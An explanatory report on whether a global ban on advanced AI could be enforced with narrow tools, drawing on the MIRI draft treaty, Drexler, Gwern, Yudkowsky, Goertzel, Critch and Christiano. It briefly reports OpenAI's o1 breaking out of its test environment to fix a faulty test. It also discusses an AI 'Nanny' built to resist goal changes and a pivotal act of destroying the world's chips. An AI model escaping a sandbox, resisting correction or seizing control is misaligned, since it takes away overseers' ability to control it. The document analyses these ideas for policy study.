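# Whether a worldwide AI ban could be enforced with narrow tools alone

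## What a worldwide AI ban would forbid and what enforcing it takes

A worldwide AI ban is meant to bind every state and forbids training or developing artificial intelligence beyond a stated limit. Its advocates mostly want to prevent superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes such a ban as a full draft treaty. MIRI is a research organization that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

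A worldwide AI ban needs an enforcer, which is a state, coalition or international body that makes others keep it. Violators are states, companies or groups that train or develop the AI the ban forbids. Whether governments would ever agree to a ban is a separate question from whether people could enforce one with narrow tools, which are systems built for one kind of task that return their results to people. If narrow tools aren't enough, enforcement might take a general agent, an AI that plans and acts by itself across many domains.

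### Training runs and the chips behind them

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, with hundreds of billions to trillions of them in the biggest models. A training run is the computation that sets these weights. Usually, a computer makes a prediction from a piece of data, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this across an enormous dataset. Pre-training sets the weights for the first time. Post-training adjusts an existing model, for example to make it better at following instructions. Inference means running a finished model to get answers, which doesn't change the weights.

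The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it. One operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Developers perform these operations on AI chips, processors specialized for the purpose, and the common yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which can do 990 trillion of them per second in 16-bit arithmetic. An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one such chip. The time a run takes follows from a simple division:

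time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each × share of peak speed achieved)

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using faster 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. A violator with 1,600 H100s could finish the larger run in 7.3 days.

Large numbers of AI chips need a lot of electricity and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, or roughly a kilowatt per chip. A hundred such chips fit into a 12-meter container.

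AI progress comes from better algorithms as well as more computation, so a ban could in principle restrict ideas too. Ideas are easy to copy and hard to inspect, which is the reason MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives for controlling hardware first. Few companies make the hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all of the advanced ones, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that TSMC depends on. Three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory. China is building its own supply chain, but an enforcer would still have only a handful of factories to watch.

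The draft restricts research as well as chips because controlling chips alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year as algorithms improve. If that pace continued for four years, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP using only about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in nine days.

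### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must report the run beforehand and open the code and data to review. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must also approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. The treaty's technical body can grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medicine, even for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

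These compute thresholds are low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use training compute as a proxy. They set the limit below the level where they expected danger because better algorithms could produce equally capable models with less compute.

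The draft would let people keep running existing models but not modify them on a large scale. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many, which inspectors cannot recall. The draft therefore caps post-training at 10²³ FLOP and counts all further training of older models as post-training. This approach depends on a judgment from August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. That judgment gets weaker with every more capable model that appears before an agreement is reached. If running a model were itself dangerous, inspectors would have to police inference too, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder.

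The draft also requires any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth around $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a declared facility, meaning a data center reported to the enforcer and open to its monitoring. States get 120 days to find and register such clusters. The enforcer then uses inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic to check that the chips are not training forbidden models. If inspectors cannot tell, the operator must switch the chips off. The technical body also tracks new chips from the factory to a declared facility. The threshold of 16 fits the training limits because an owner just below it would need two years to reach the prohibited level of training. The draft restricts research into decentralized training partly because many small owners could pool their chips over the internet.

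The draft also restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose models and into better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted. To check compliance, the draft provides for interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors inside selected organizations. It also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum.

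The United States and China would run this system through an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, needs the Council's approval, and the host state then has 24 hours to grant access. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The draft compensates by having each country maintain its own verification effort through its intelligence services, which implies that the inspection system is not the final safeguard between the two strongest parties.

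The draft sets out escalating responses to a violation. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions. For serious cases the draft authorizes "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council come first, except in emergencies. Parties may take these actions against states that never signed, so an agreement among some countries could amount to a ban on every country. A party that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, during which the others may ensure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

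### How high to set the limit

Three other proposals set a prohibition threshold, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) sets it at 10²⁵ FLOP, while *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) set it at 10²⁷ FLOP. The last two columns of the table below assume the efficiency of the 16-chip example and one kilowatt per chip.

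| Proposal | Prohibits training above | H100s needed to get there in 100 days | Approximate power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | about 120 | 0.1 MW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 1,200 | 1.2 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 120,000 | 120 MW |

A lower limit can be broken with a smaller cluster, which costs less, draws less power and looks more like any other building. Many more companies, universities and governments could also break it, so the enforcer has more suspects to watch and violations are harder to detect.

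That seems to favor the high limits, but they leave less safety margin. The thousandfold gap between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP equals a little over six years of algorithmic progress at a factor of three per year, and a ban set at 10²⁷ gives up those years from the start. The high-limit proposals also contain lower tiers. Miotti and colleagues would require licenses from 10²⁵ FLOP, and for any computing capacity above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, only about 100 H100s. An enforcer of those rules would still want to know about fairly small clusters, though overlooking one would matter less.

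### No ban in force

As of late November 2026, no government had agreed to such a ban. The campaign for one continues, and *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. The agreements that governments and companies have signed are much weaker.

In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, September 2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation.

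The same month, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to share practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After another meeting in Shenzhen, he said Trump and Xi Jinping wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

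Neither the accord nor the dialogue caps training. In MIRI's proposed path to its treaty, secure channels between American and Chinese officials are the second step and negotiated limits on training are the third, so the alert channel could be an early step toward the treaty, but it could just as easily be the last one taken. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026).

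At a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed something short of a ban. He urged member states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, which he wants in place by 2027. He added that the aim was not to stop innovation, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

### The four tasks of enforcement

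Koopmanschap and Barten divide the technical work of enforcing a ban into keeping monitored chips from being misused, keeping new chips from being diverted, and detecting what remains hidden. Their analysis ends once the enforcer has detected a violation, but enforcement has to continue past that point. In full, it involves four tasks: finding hidden compute, attributing violations, stopping training runs and coercing states that refuse to comply.

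A hypothetical example shows how each leads to the next. Norvale, a company based in a country that has signed the MIRI draft, keeps 1,200 H100s off the national register and installs them in a disused cold store. The chips draw a little over a megawatt and, at the efficiency assumed above, will pass 10²⁴ FLOP in just under ten days.

Hidden compute means AI chips that the enforcer does not know about or cannot locate, as Norvale's are at the start. Satellite images, electricity records or an unhappy employee might lead inspectors to the cold store. Chip records might also help, because inspectors who have tracked every chip since it left the factory will know that 1,200 are missing before they know where to look. Norvale could instead have disguised the training run as permitted work at a declared facility, so the inspectors' task also includes checking what declared chips are doing.

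After locating the chips, the enforcer still has to attribute the prohibited activity, which means establishing, to a standard that others accept, who owns, runs or ordered it. A shell company holds the lease on the cold store, a reseller in a second country bought the chips, and the engineers log in from a third. Norvale's government says the site mines cryptocurrency. Even if the enforcer is certain that this is false, it may have trouble persuading other governments, especially if sharing its best evidence would expose an informant.

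Interdiction is stopping a prohibited training run before it finishes, by court order, by cutting the power or by more violent means. The draft's ordinary procedure allows five days for an explanation and one more for access to the site. The chips keep running during that time, so six of Norvale's ten days are gone even if the Council decides instantly. The delay is less alarming than it sounds because the prohibited line is below the level where Scher and colleagues expected danger. The same 1,200 chips would need two years and eight months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A larger hidden cluster or a better algorithm would shorten that, and the enforcer may not know which it is facing.

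If Norvale's government closes the site, the case is over. If it bars the inspectors, or turns out to have ordered the project, the enforcer has to turn to coercion, which means making a state comply by threatening or imposing penalties, from sanctions up to force. Weak attribution is most damaging at this point, because few countries will join sanctions over a charge they do not believe. The tasks can also come in a different order. An enforcer might cut the power before it knows who gave the orders, and if a state refuses to join the ban, coercion could come before anyone has found any chips.

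## What counts as a narrow tool

A narrow tool has two properties that people often confuse. It is narrow because it can do only a few kinds of task, and it is a tool because it gives an answer to somebody who decides what to do with it. An agent, by contrast, takes the next step itself and may pursue an open-ended goal of its own. The distinction matters because an enforcer might need a system with broad abilities that doesn't act alone, or a narrow system that does.

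### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes AI systems along three dimensions. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it can handle tasks that nobody deliberately trained it for and learn new ones, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at whatever it does best.

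A system can be strong in one dimension and weak in another. Aguirre classes GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, as general but not autonomous. A self-driving car is autonomous, steering and braking without human input, but it can only drive. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, reaches expert level in a single field.

A narrow tool may be far better than any person at its one job, since the definition doesn't depend on intelligence. It may also take little compute to train. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and AlphaFold a hundred-thousandth of that, or roughly 2 × 10²⁰. The MIRI draft requires permission only from 10²² FLOP, so an enforcer could train fifty AlphaFolds before their combined compute reached that threshold. GPT-4 took twenty times the amount the draft prohibits.

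Aguirre warns that pushing hard on one dimension tends to raise the others, and that people may easily turn a very general and capable system into an autonomous one. He therefore defines a "passive" system as one with very little ability to act without direct human involvement, even after modest modification. A language model that any programmer can connect to a browser and a command line fails that test, even if its present user only asks it questions. It is a tool only as long as people keep it in that role. A building classifier is a tool because of how engineers built it, and no modest modification would enable it to plan anything.

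### Four cases

Suppose an enforcer is looking for Norvale's 1,200 chips in the disused cold store.

Enforcement might start with an image classifier that scans satellite pictures and gives an analyst a list of buildings ranked by how much they resemble a data center. The classifier does nothing else, so it is a narrow tool on any reasonable definition. It fits Aguirre's definition of "narrow" because it has a fixed and limited scope that its makers trained it for.

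An analyst might also give a language model several thousand shipping records and ask which consignments of servers have no matching delivery. This task is as bounded as the classifier's, and the analyst can check the answer against the original records. But the model isn't narrow, because it could also draft a treaty or write computer code. It is a supervised general model, meaning one with broad abilities that people use for bounded tasks while making each consequential decision themselves. Its breadth matters less if a specialized program could replace it. If a program trained only to extract names, dates and quantities from customs forms would produce nearly the same answer, the general model is just a convenience. If the records are in thirty languages and smugglers wrote half of them to mislead inspectors, the answer may depend heavily on the model's general knowledge.

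A security pipeline built on a general model is harder to classify. In one example, ordinary software collects network logs, a general model suggests which entries point to an intrusion, another program tests each suggestion, and an engineer approves any response. From the outside, the pipeline does one thing. Aguirre favors such composite systems because people can monitor how the parts work together, though in his version no single part comes close to matching top human experts across nearly all cognitive tasks. Calling the pipeline narrow would still be misleading if it can't work without the general model. It belongs with the supervised general models as long as the engineer approves its responses. If the engineer leaves and the pipeline starts choosing its own targets, it becomes an agent, though one that works in a single field.

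The last case is an agent told to find and stop violators, which has no fixed output. It would have to choose between searching images and paying an informant, decide whether "stop" permits an attack on a power grid, and judge when it has finished. It may never finish, since new violators can always appear. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen quotes a useful test from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who seems to have introduced the term "tool AI" in 2011. Karnofsky says a tool and an agent can both calculate which action would score best on some measure, but the tool then displays the calculation, while the agent carries out the action. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user.

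| | People act on its output | It acts by itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One kind of task | Building classifier (narrow tool) | Self-driving car |
| Many kinds of task | Language model reading shipping records (supervised general model) | Agent told to find and stop violators (general agent) |

Only the bottom-right cell contains a general agent. If some part of enforcement needs split-second automation, that is a reason to build something like the self-driving car. If another part needs broad knowledge, a supervised model may supply it. Anyone arguing for a general agent has to show that a single job needs both.

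### Three readings of "narrow tools alone"

From here on, this report uses "narrow tools alone" in the strict sense. The enforcer has specialized systems and human institutions (analysts, inspectors, courts, intelligence services and, as a last resort, armed forces), but no general models or general agents.

A looser reading, used as a fallback, also allows supervised general models. Each task should be judged under both readings, because the failure of specialized software doesn't prove that only a general agent would work. Under the MIRI draft, the enforcer could keep running the general models that existed when the ban began, but the cap on post-training would limit how far it could adapt them. Its general models would improve slowly, while a successful violator's might improve faster.

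The phrase could also mean software that enforces the ban without any human decisions, but nobody defends that. The MIRI draft depends on inspectors and a council of governments, and Aguirre's plan on regulators, courts and an international agency.

### Drexler's AI services

The most developed case for getting broad abilities without a general agent is K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). It describes AI systems as performing tasks, or "services", for clients. Drexler expects people to automate more and more of these services, including the tasks that make up AI research, so that developers could produce a new service whenever somebody needed one. On this view, general intelligence is a property of the whole stock of services together with the ability to add to it, and no single system has to possess it. His workshop slides from January 2019, *The Comprehensive AI Services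 framework*, summarize the idea as "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI", where the C stands for "comprehensive" and AGI is artificial general intelligence.

Drexler's main example is translation. A translator takes in one text and puts out another, and then its task is finished. More knowledge of chemistry, history or psychology would improve the translations. But if developers reward a system for translating well and using little computation, any computation it spends on anything else lowers its reward. A system can therefore have broad knowledge of the world without making plans for it. Drexler also allows for agents, each with a limited task, as one product among others.

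Advice is riskier than translation because an adviser can affect the world through the people who listen. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, an online discussion, gives the example of a medical system that predicts a patient will kill himself if told he will soon die in terrible pain. The system tells him this and records the disease as eliminated at no cost. Drexler proposes training advisers on what would happen if people followed the advice, and never on whether they follow it, so that frightening or flattering people would not improve an adviser's score. He concedes that competition may still reward advisers that flatter. An enforcer should similarly grade the building classifier on whether the flagged sites turn out to hold chips, not on how many raids it prompts.

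Drexler wrote just before large language models became widely used. One general model now translates, summarizes and writes code, which he had expected separate systems to do. This weakens his prediction about how developers would build services. It weakens his point about tasks less, because a company can confine a general model to one service. But the result is a supervised general model, so many of the services now called narrow support only the fallback reading.

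### Why tools might turn into agents

Gwern thinks that a world of tools would not last, because agents perform better and people will choose them. The argument has four premises.

One is that people are slow. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a process:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

If the human takes a share h of the original time and the machine's share becomes s times faster, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1 ÷ h, however large s gets. In Gwern's example, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, better software can never make the system more than twice as fast. As the software improves, its owner gains more by removing the overseer.

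Another, more original premise is that agency improves thinking as well as acting. A system that chooses which data to study learns faster than one that is given its data. Suppose it has to find the point on a line where "no" changes to "yes". With random examples, it needs a number proportional to 1 ÷ ε to reduce its error to ε. If it can pick each example, it can halve the remaining interval every time, so the number grows only with log(1 ÷ ε). For an error of one in a thousand, ignoring constants, that is about ten examples instead of a thousand. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

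Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by declining to act, so with enough experience to learn when acting is unhelpful, it should never do worse than a tool. He also holds that anyone who forgoes this advantage will fall behind competitors. In chess, teams of humans and computers were once stronger than computers alone, but by around 2007 human errors increasingly decided their games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Gwern grants that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the competitive pressure to remain.

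Two shorter arguments support the same conclusion. *Tools want to become agents* observes that if someone asks a planning tool for the best plan using all available resources, the tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that engineers cannot get docile tools just by wanting them, because training for effectiveness also makes systems more driven. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. Both arguments concern systems that can plan, so they count against the fallback reading but have little force against a building classifier.

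### Where autonomy gains little

Gwern's claim is about what people will generally prefer, so it can hold for trading firms and still be wrong about a particular job in enforcement. Much depends on how long the rest of the process takes. Suppose an analyst spends four hours checking the classifier's shortlist before the enforcer files a complaint about Norvale. The MIRI draft then allows six days for an explanation and access. An agent that did the analyst's work instantly would cut the total by less than 3 percent, from 148 hours to 144. Removing the six days would require a different treaty, in which governments let software accuse them and rule on their answer.

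A large caseload doesn't change this much either. Alerts about buildings can be divided among analysts, whereas hiring a second trader doesn't shorten the delay that a person adds to each trade. A thousand alerts a day, at ten minutes each, would keep about 21 analysts busy for eight hours. The main danger is that analysts who trust the system will stop checking it, a problem Gwern raises about all tools. An enforcer can guard against that by adding sites it already knows about to the list and seeing whether the analysts notice.

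The learning premise also supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to, because most of Gwern's examples of useful agency are choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image to examine more closely or which example to train on next. An image classifier can get much of the benefit of choosing its training data by flagging low-confidence pictures for analysts to label, and it is still a narrow tool.

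Drexler responds to the point about competition by distinguishing tactical from strategic decisions. He accepts that people will give machines control over missile guidance and financial trading because of the need for speed. But he argues that strategic decisions usually allow more time, and that a system that can make an excellent decision could also offer a person several excellent options. When a fast response is essential, people can set the conditions for it in advance, as the United States has done in its nuclear planning. An enforcer could likewise decide beforehand what evidence would justify cutting a site's power.

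These replies work only if someone can specify the job's output beforehand and the decision can wait for a person. Listing suspicious buildings meets both conditions. Breaking into a defended computer network may meet neither, since the attacker cannot know which steps will be useful before seeing the defenses, and automated defenders might respond within seconds.

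## The argument that only a general agent could enforce a halt

Gwern argues that people will prefer agents. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that nothing weaker than a dangerously powerful AI could stop other people from building one.

If he is right, a worldwide AI ban is nearly self-defeating. Its advocates want it to last until somebody knows how to make superintelligence safe, but the enforcer would already need a safe AI that is close to superintelligent. The enforcer would also have to break the ban, because an AI that could police the world would presumably need far more compute than the ban permits.

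### The argument in five steps

Points 4 to 7 of Yudkowsky's list amount to the following argument:

1. Once one developer can build an AI that could destroy the world, weaker and weaker developers will become able to build one too.
2. Preventing catastrophe therefore takes an act large enough to stop all of them.
3. If existing means were enough for such an act, people could perform it now, without waiting for AI. They can't.
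4. So the act requires an AI that can work out things people can't.
5. An AI with that much cognitive power isn't safe through weakness.

Yudkowsky calls such an act pivotal, meaning that it alone prevents everyone else from building a catastrophic AI. A "pivotal weak act" would be one that people could perform with an AI too weak to be dangerous, and he concludes that none exists. Making an AI weak enough to be safe is easy, but it isn't sufficient. In his example, a sponge is safe, but owning one would not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) quotes the conclusion with approval but rejects the plan that seems to follow from it.

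The opening premise has numbers behind it. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. The threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability, which Scher and colleagues cite, gives a similar picture. If nobody buys more chips and new algorithms reach everyone, a weaker developer trails the leader by

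lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly improvement factor)

At a factor of three per year, a developer with a ninth of the leader's compute reaches the same point two years after the leader, and one with a thousandth reaches it after a little over six years.

But Yudkowsky says that restraint by the strongest developers only delays the danger unless hardware and software progress stops completely worldwide. The MIRI draft's limits on chips and research are meant to bring about that halt. If algorithms stopped improving, the divisor in the formula would be log 1, which is zero, and the weaker developer would never catch up. Even under a leaky ban, if underground research still improved algorithms by a factor of 1.3 a year, the developer with a thousandth of the leader's compute would need 26 years to catch up instead of six. So a ban that works would remove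 much of the reason to think only a pivotal act can help.

The argument also concludes only that a powerful AI is needed, and that isn't necessarily a general agent. AlphaFold already does something people can't do by thought alone, and it's harmless on its own. A general agent is needed only if the missing ability is something like broad planning against people who resist. Yudkowsky's next point on the list partly supports the step from a powerful AI to a general agent. He argues that the methods that best solve the problems we care about also solve problems we'd rather leave unsolved, just as any program able to drive red cars can drive blue ones. That is persuasive about planning, but it has little force against a program that sorts satellite pictures.

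### What "burn all GPUs" measures

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are a type of chip that includes the H100 and the smaller ones in gaming computers. In his example, a powerful AI builds microscopic machines that find and destroy these chips all over the world.

He says he wouldn't want anyone to do this. The machines would have to operate in a complicated open environment, which would make it needlessly difficult to align the AI, meaning to give it the goals its makers want. He uses the example to indicate how much power someone would need to keep everybody else from destroying the world within the next six months or three years, and calls it a mild overestimate. It also lets him discuss the scale of the problem without advocating anything, since every real pivotal act he knows of is far outside what people can respectably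 propose in public. In a later reply to Critch, he added that he had picked the phrase to be frank about how frightening such acts are.

Burning all GPUs is a poor measure of what it would take to enforce a ban among states. It means getting past every owner on Earth without anyone's help, including owners who would have handed over their chips if a court had asked. Under the MIRI draft, the enforcer has to hunt only for the chips missing from its records. Somebody who burned the world's chips would also have to keep factories from replacing them, a permanent job closer to policing than to a single act. The overestimate is more than mild when most governments cooperate, though it may be mild if the United States or China refuses, because the enforcer then has to overpower an equal.

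The example also overstates how much enforcement depends on thinking. Even with a brilliant design for chip-eating machines, somebody would have to build the factory, wait months for components and test prototypes that fail. A better planner would save some of that time but would still have to wait for parts. In the case of Norvale's cold store, the enforcer lacks a reliable tip and a government willing to act on it.

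### The AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, who designs general AI systems, had reached a similar conclusion more than a decade earlier. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he suggested building a limited general AI to keep the world under control and hold off the Singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, until people had worked out how to make it go well. His journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) describes the overseer as having "mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers".

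"Mildly" understates the Nanny's abilities. In the 2011 sketch, it is as far above humans as humans are above apes. It has access to surveillance systems all over the world and controls a huge number of robots, along with robot factories and self-driving cars. Its makers program it to resist changes to its goals and rapid changes to its own intelligence. It must block technologies that threaten its work, avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them beforehand, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It also has to help abolish disease and scarcity. The Nanny is a fully general agent, and enforcing a halt is only part of its job.

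Goertzel gives five premises of his own. He holds that it is impractical to stop technology from advancing, that small groups can do increasing damage with fewer resources, and that people are losing the ability to monitor what others develop. He adds that a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that brings about a good Singularity, and that a permanent limit on technology would be undesirable.

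The premise about monitoring bears most directly on a ban, and his support for it is thin. He says that government regulators are slow and unsophisticated. Yet he answers the complaint that worldwide surveillance is too hard to build by saying that the technology is advancing very fast for ordinary reasons, and he cites David Brin's book *The Transparent Society* for the prospect that everyone will soon see what everyone else is doing. If so, human institutions would have the raw information too. They might have too much of it to process themselves, but classifiers and perhaps supervised general models could sort it without controlling the world's robots.

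He also accepts that installing a Nanny would take something like a world government. Either one party would impose it without asking permission, or the most powerful governments would cooperate far more closely than they do now. Governments that cooperated that closely could probably agree to a ban as well, and would have less need of the Nanny. So installing a Nanny peacefully would require much of the political will whose absence was the reason for wanting one.

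Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a Nanny safe would mean solving most of the original problem. Goertzel's own list of goals makes this plausible. To avoid actions that most people would oppose, the Nanny has to predict what billions of people would think of plans they have never heard of, and then give their views the weight its makers intended. In reply to a related objection, Goertzel argues that an AI that doesn't rewrite itself avoids the hardest problem, which is keeping its goals fixed while its intelligence grows enormously. He's right that this removes one difficulty, but he admits that nobody can specify the goals precisely, and that the Nanny might misread even the instruction to consider whether it has misread them. He proposes getting a feel for how it behaves before giving it much power, which helps only if it behaves the same way afterwards.

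The objection is a good reason not to build a Nanny. It doesn't bear on whether anybody needs one.

### Lacking ability and lacking will

The argument depends mostly on Yudkowsky's third premise, that people would already have acted if existing means were enough. As stated, this premise conflates not having acted with being unable to act. People often don't do things they could do, because they don't want to, the sacrifice is too great, or they don't trust others to do their share.

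Yudkowsky argues that ability is the obstacle because anyone trying to stop dangerous AI faces other actors who are roughly as powerful and don't want to be stopped. That is true when one AI company tries to stop another, or when the United States tries to stop China. But a state has far more power than a company under its jurisdiction, so Norvale's own government could send the police to stop it, at least if Norvale has no general agent of its own to defend it.

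A small calculation shows how the obstacles differ. Suppose a government compares joining a ban with carrying on as before:

net gain from joining = b − c − q × L

Suppose a government joins a halt only if b − c − qL is positive, where b is what it gains from a halt that everyone keeps, c is the cost of monitoring and lost business, q is the chance that a rival cheats undetected, and L is the loss if that happens. With invented values of 10 for b, 3 for c, 50 for L and 0.2 for q, the result is −3 and the government stays out. If better detection halves q to 0.1, the result is +2 and the government joins, without anyone having acquired superhuman planning ability. A method of checking what chips are doing without exposing trade secrets could have the same effect by lowering c, and it wouldn't involve superhuman planning either.

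Scher and colleagues have roughly this situation in mind when they make verification central to their draft, since the parties don't trust each other. A tool that proves compliance could turn "we would stop if they did" into an agreement. The premise leaves out this possibility because it concerns only whether existing means could fully enforce a halt at today's costs and levels of suspicion.

The obvious reply is that better tools won't make a government want a halt. If a government thinks superintelligence is harmless, or expects to win the race to it, b is zero or negative, and no improvement in c or q will make it join. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet.

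Some people who reject pivotal acts are also pessimistic about this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano agrees that "don't build powerful AI" is a difficult policy problem and says it requires a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of meeting such a challenge, but the response to COVID lowered his estimate. The usual comparison in the 2022 debates was gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The world had not banned it, even though everyone knows what a plague is and no giant industry supports the work.

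The reply is correct about b, but it changes what the argument proves. If governments lack the will to enforce a ban, the superhuman AI's job is to persuade, replace or overpower them, which may well take a general agent. Finding chips would be a minor part of its work. But if the main governments want to keep the ban, the five premises give almost no reason to think that keeping it requires cognitive abilities people lack.

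Political will can also change much faster than the ability to enforce a halt. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI describes how the release of ChatGPT shifted discussion among policymakers and the public within about a year, and admits that it had not predicted the level of interest it then met in the US Senate. An enforcer that starts designing its monitoring only once governments are frightened may start too late. MIRI therefore recommends building an "off switch" in the meantime, meaning the legal and technical capability to close a dangerous project, or halt the whole field, if policymakers later decide to. In terms of the calculation, this is work on c and q while b is still too low, and it is useful only if b rises.

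Tools may also affect b. Christiano hopes that AI systems will provide, among other things, convincing demonstrations of the danger. A government that has watched a model misbehave in a controlled test may value a halt more than one that has only read an essay about the danger. But counting on this would be unwise, because the same demonstration also shows a government how powerful the technology is.

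### Many institutions instead of one act

Yudkowsky uses the word "act" in his second premise, which suggests a single actor. Critch separates the outcome from the way people reach it. His example of a pivotal outcome is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet is much more secure and a network of devices is ready to use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. He would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each did part of the work, such as designing or installing the emitters. He deliberately leaves open whether this system would be enough.

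Critch's main argument for the process is that planning to act alone causes problems before the act itself. A laboratory that plans to burn the world's GPUs frightens other laboratories, which then rush to carry out a pivotal act of their own first. It also has to hire people who are willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its chief executive may reasonably worry that they will steal the AI. A change made in many pieces doesn't cause the same alarm. Critch doesn't predict that this route will succeed, only that it is safer and more practical than one laboratory acting alone.

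Christiano objects to the solitary route because many of Yudkowsky's examples require a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. A company with that much power could restrict computers, but it could just as well dictate a new world order, and Christiano points out that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He says someone would need extreme confidence about the details of politics to prefer that route to ordinary political influence, and he doesn't think Yudkowsky knows enough about government to have it. He also denies that any one act has to be pivotal, since AI systems could lower the risk in several smaller ways, such as speeding up safety research.

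Yudkowsky gave Critch a good answer in the comments, asking who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would inflict on countries that refused. He said that a proposal can sound less frightening merely because it is vague, and that nobody can tell whether Critch's really is less frightening until Critch makes it more specific. Another commenter asked what the system would do if the emitters belonged to the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia.

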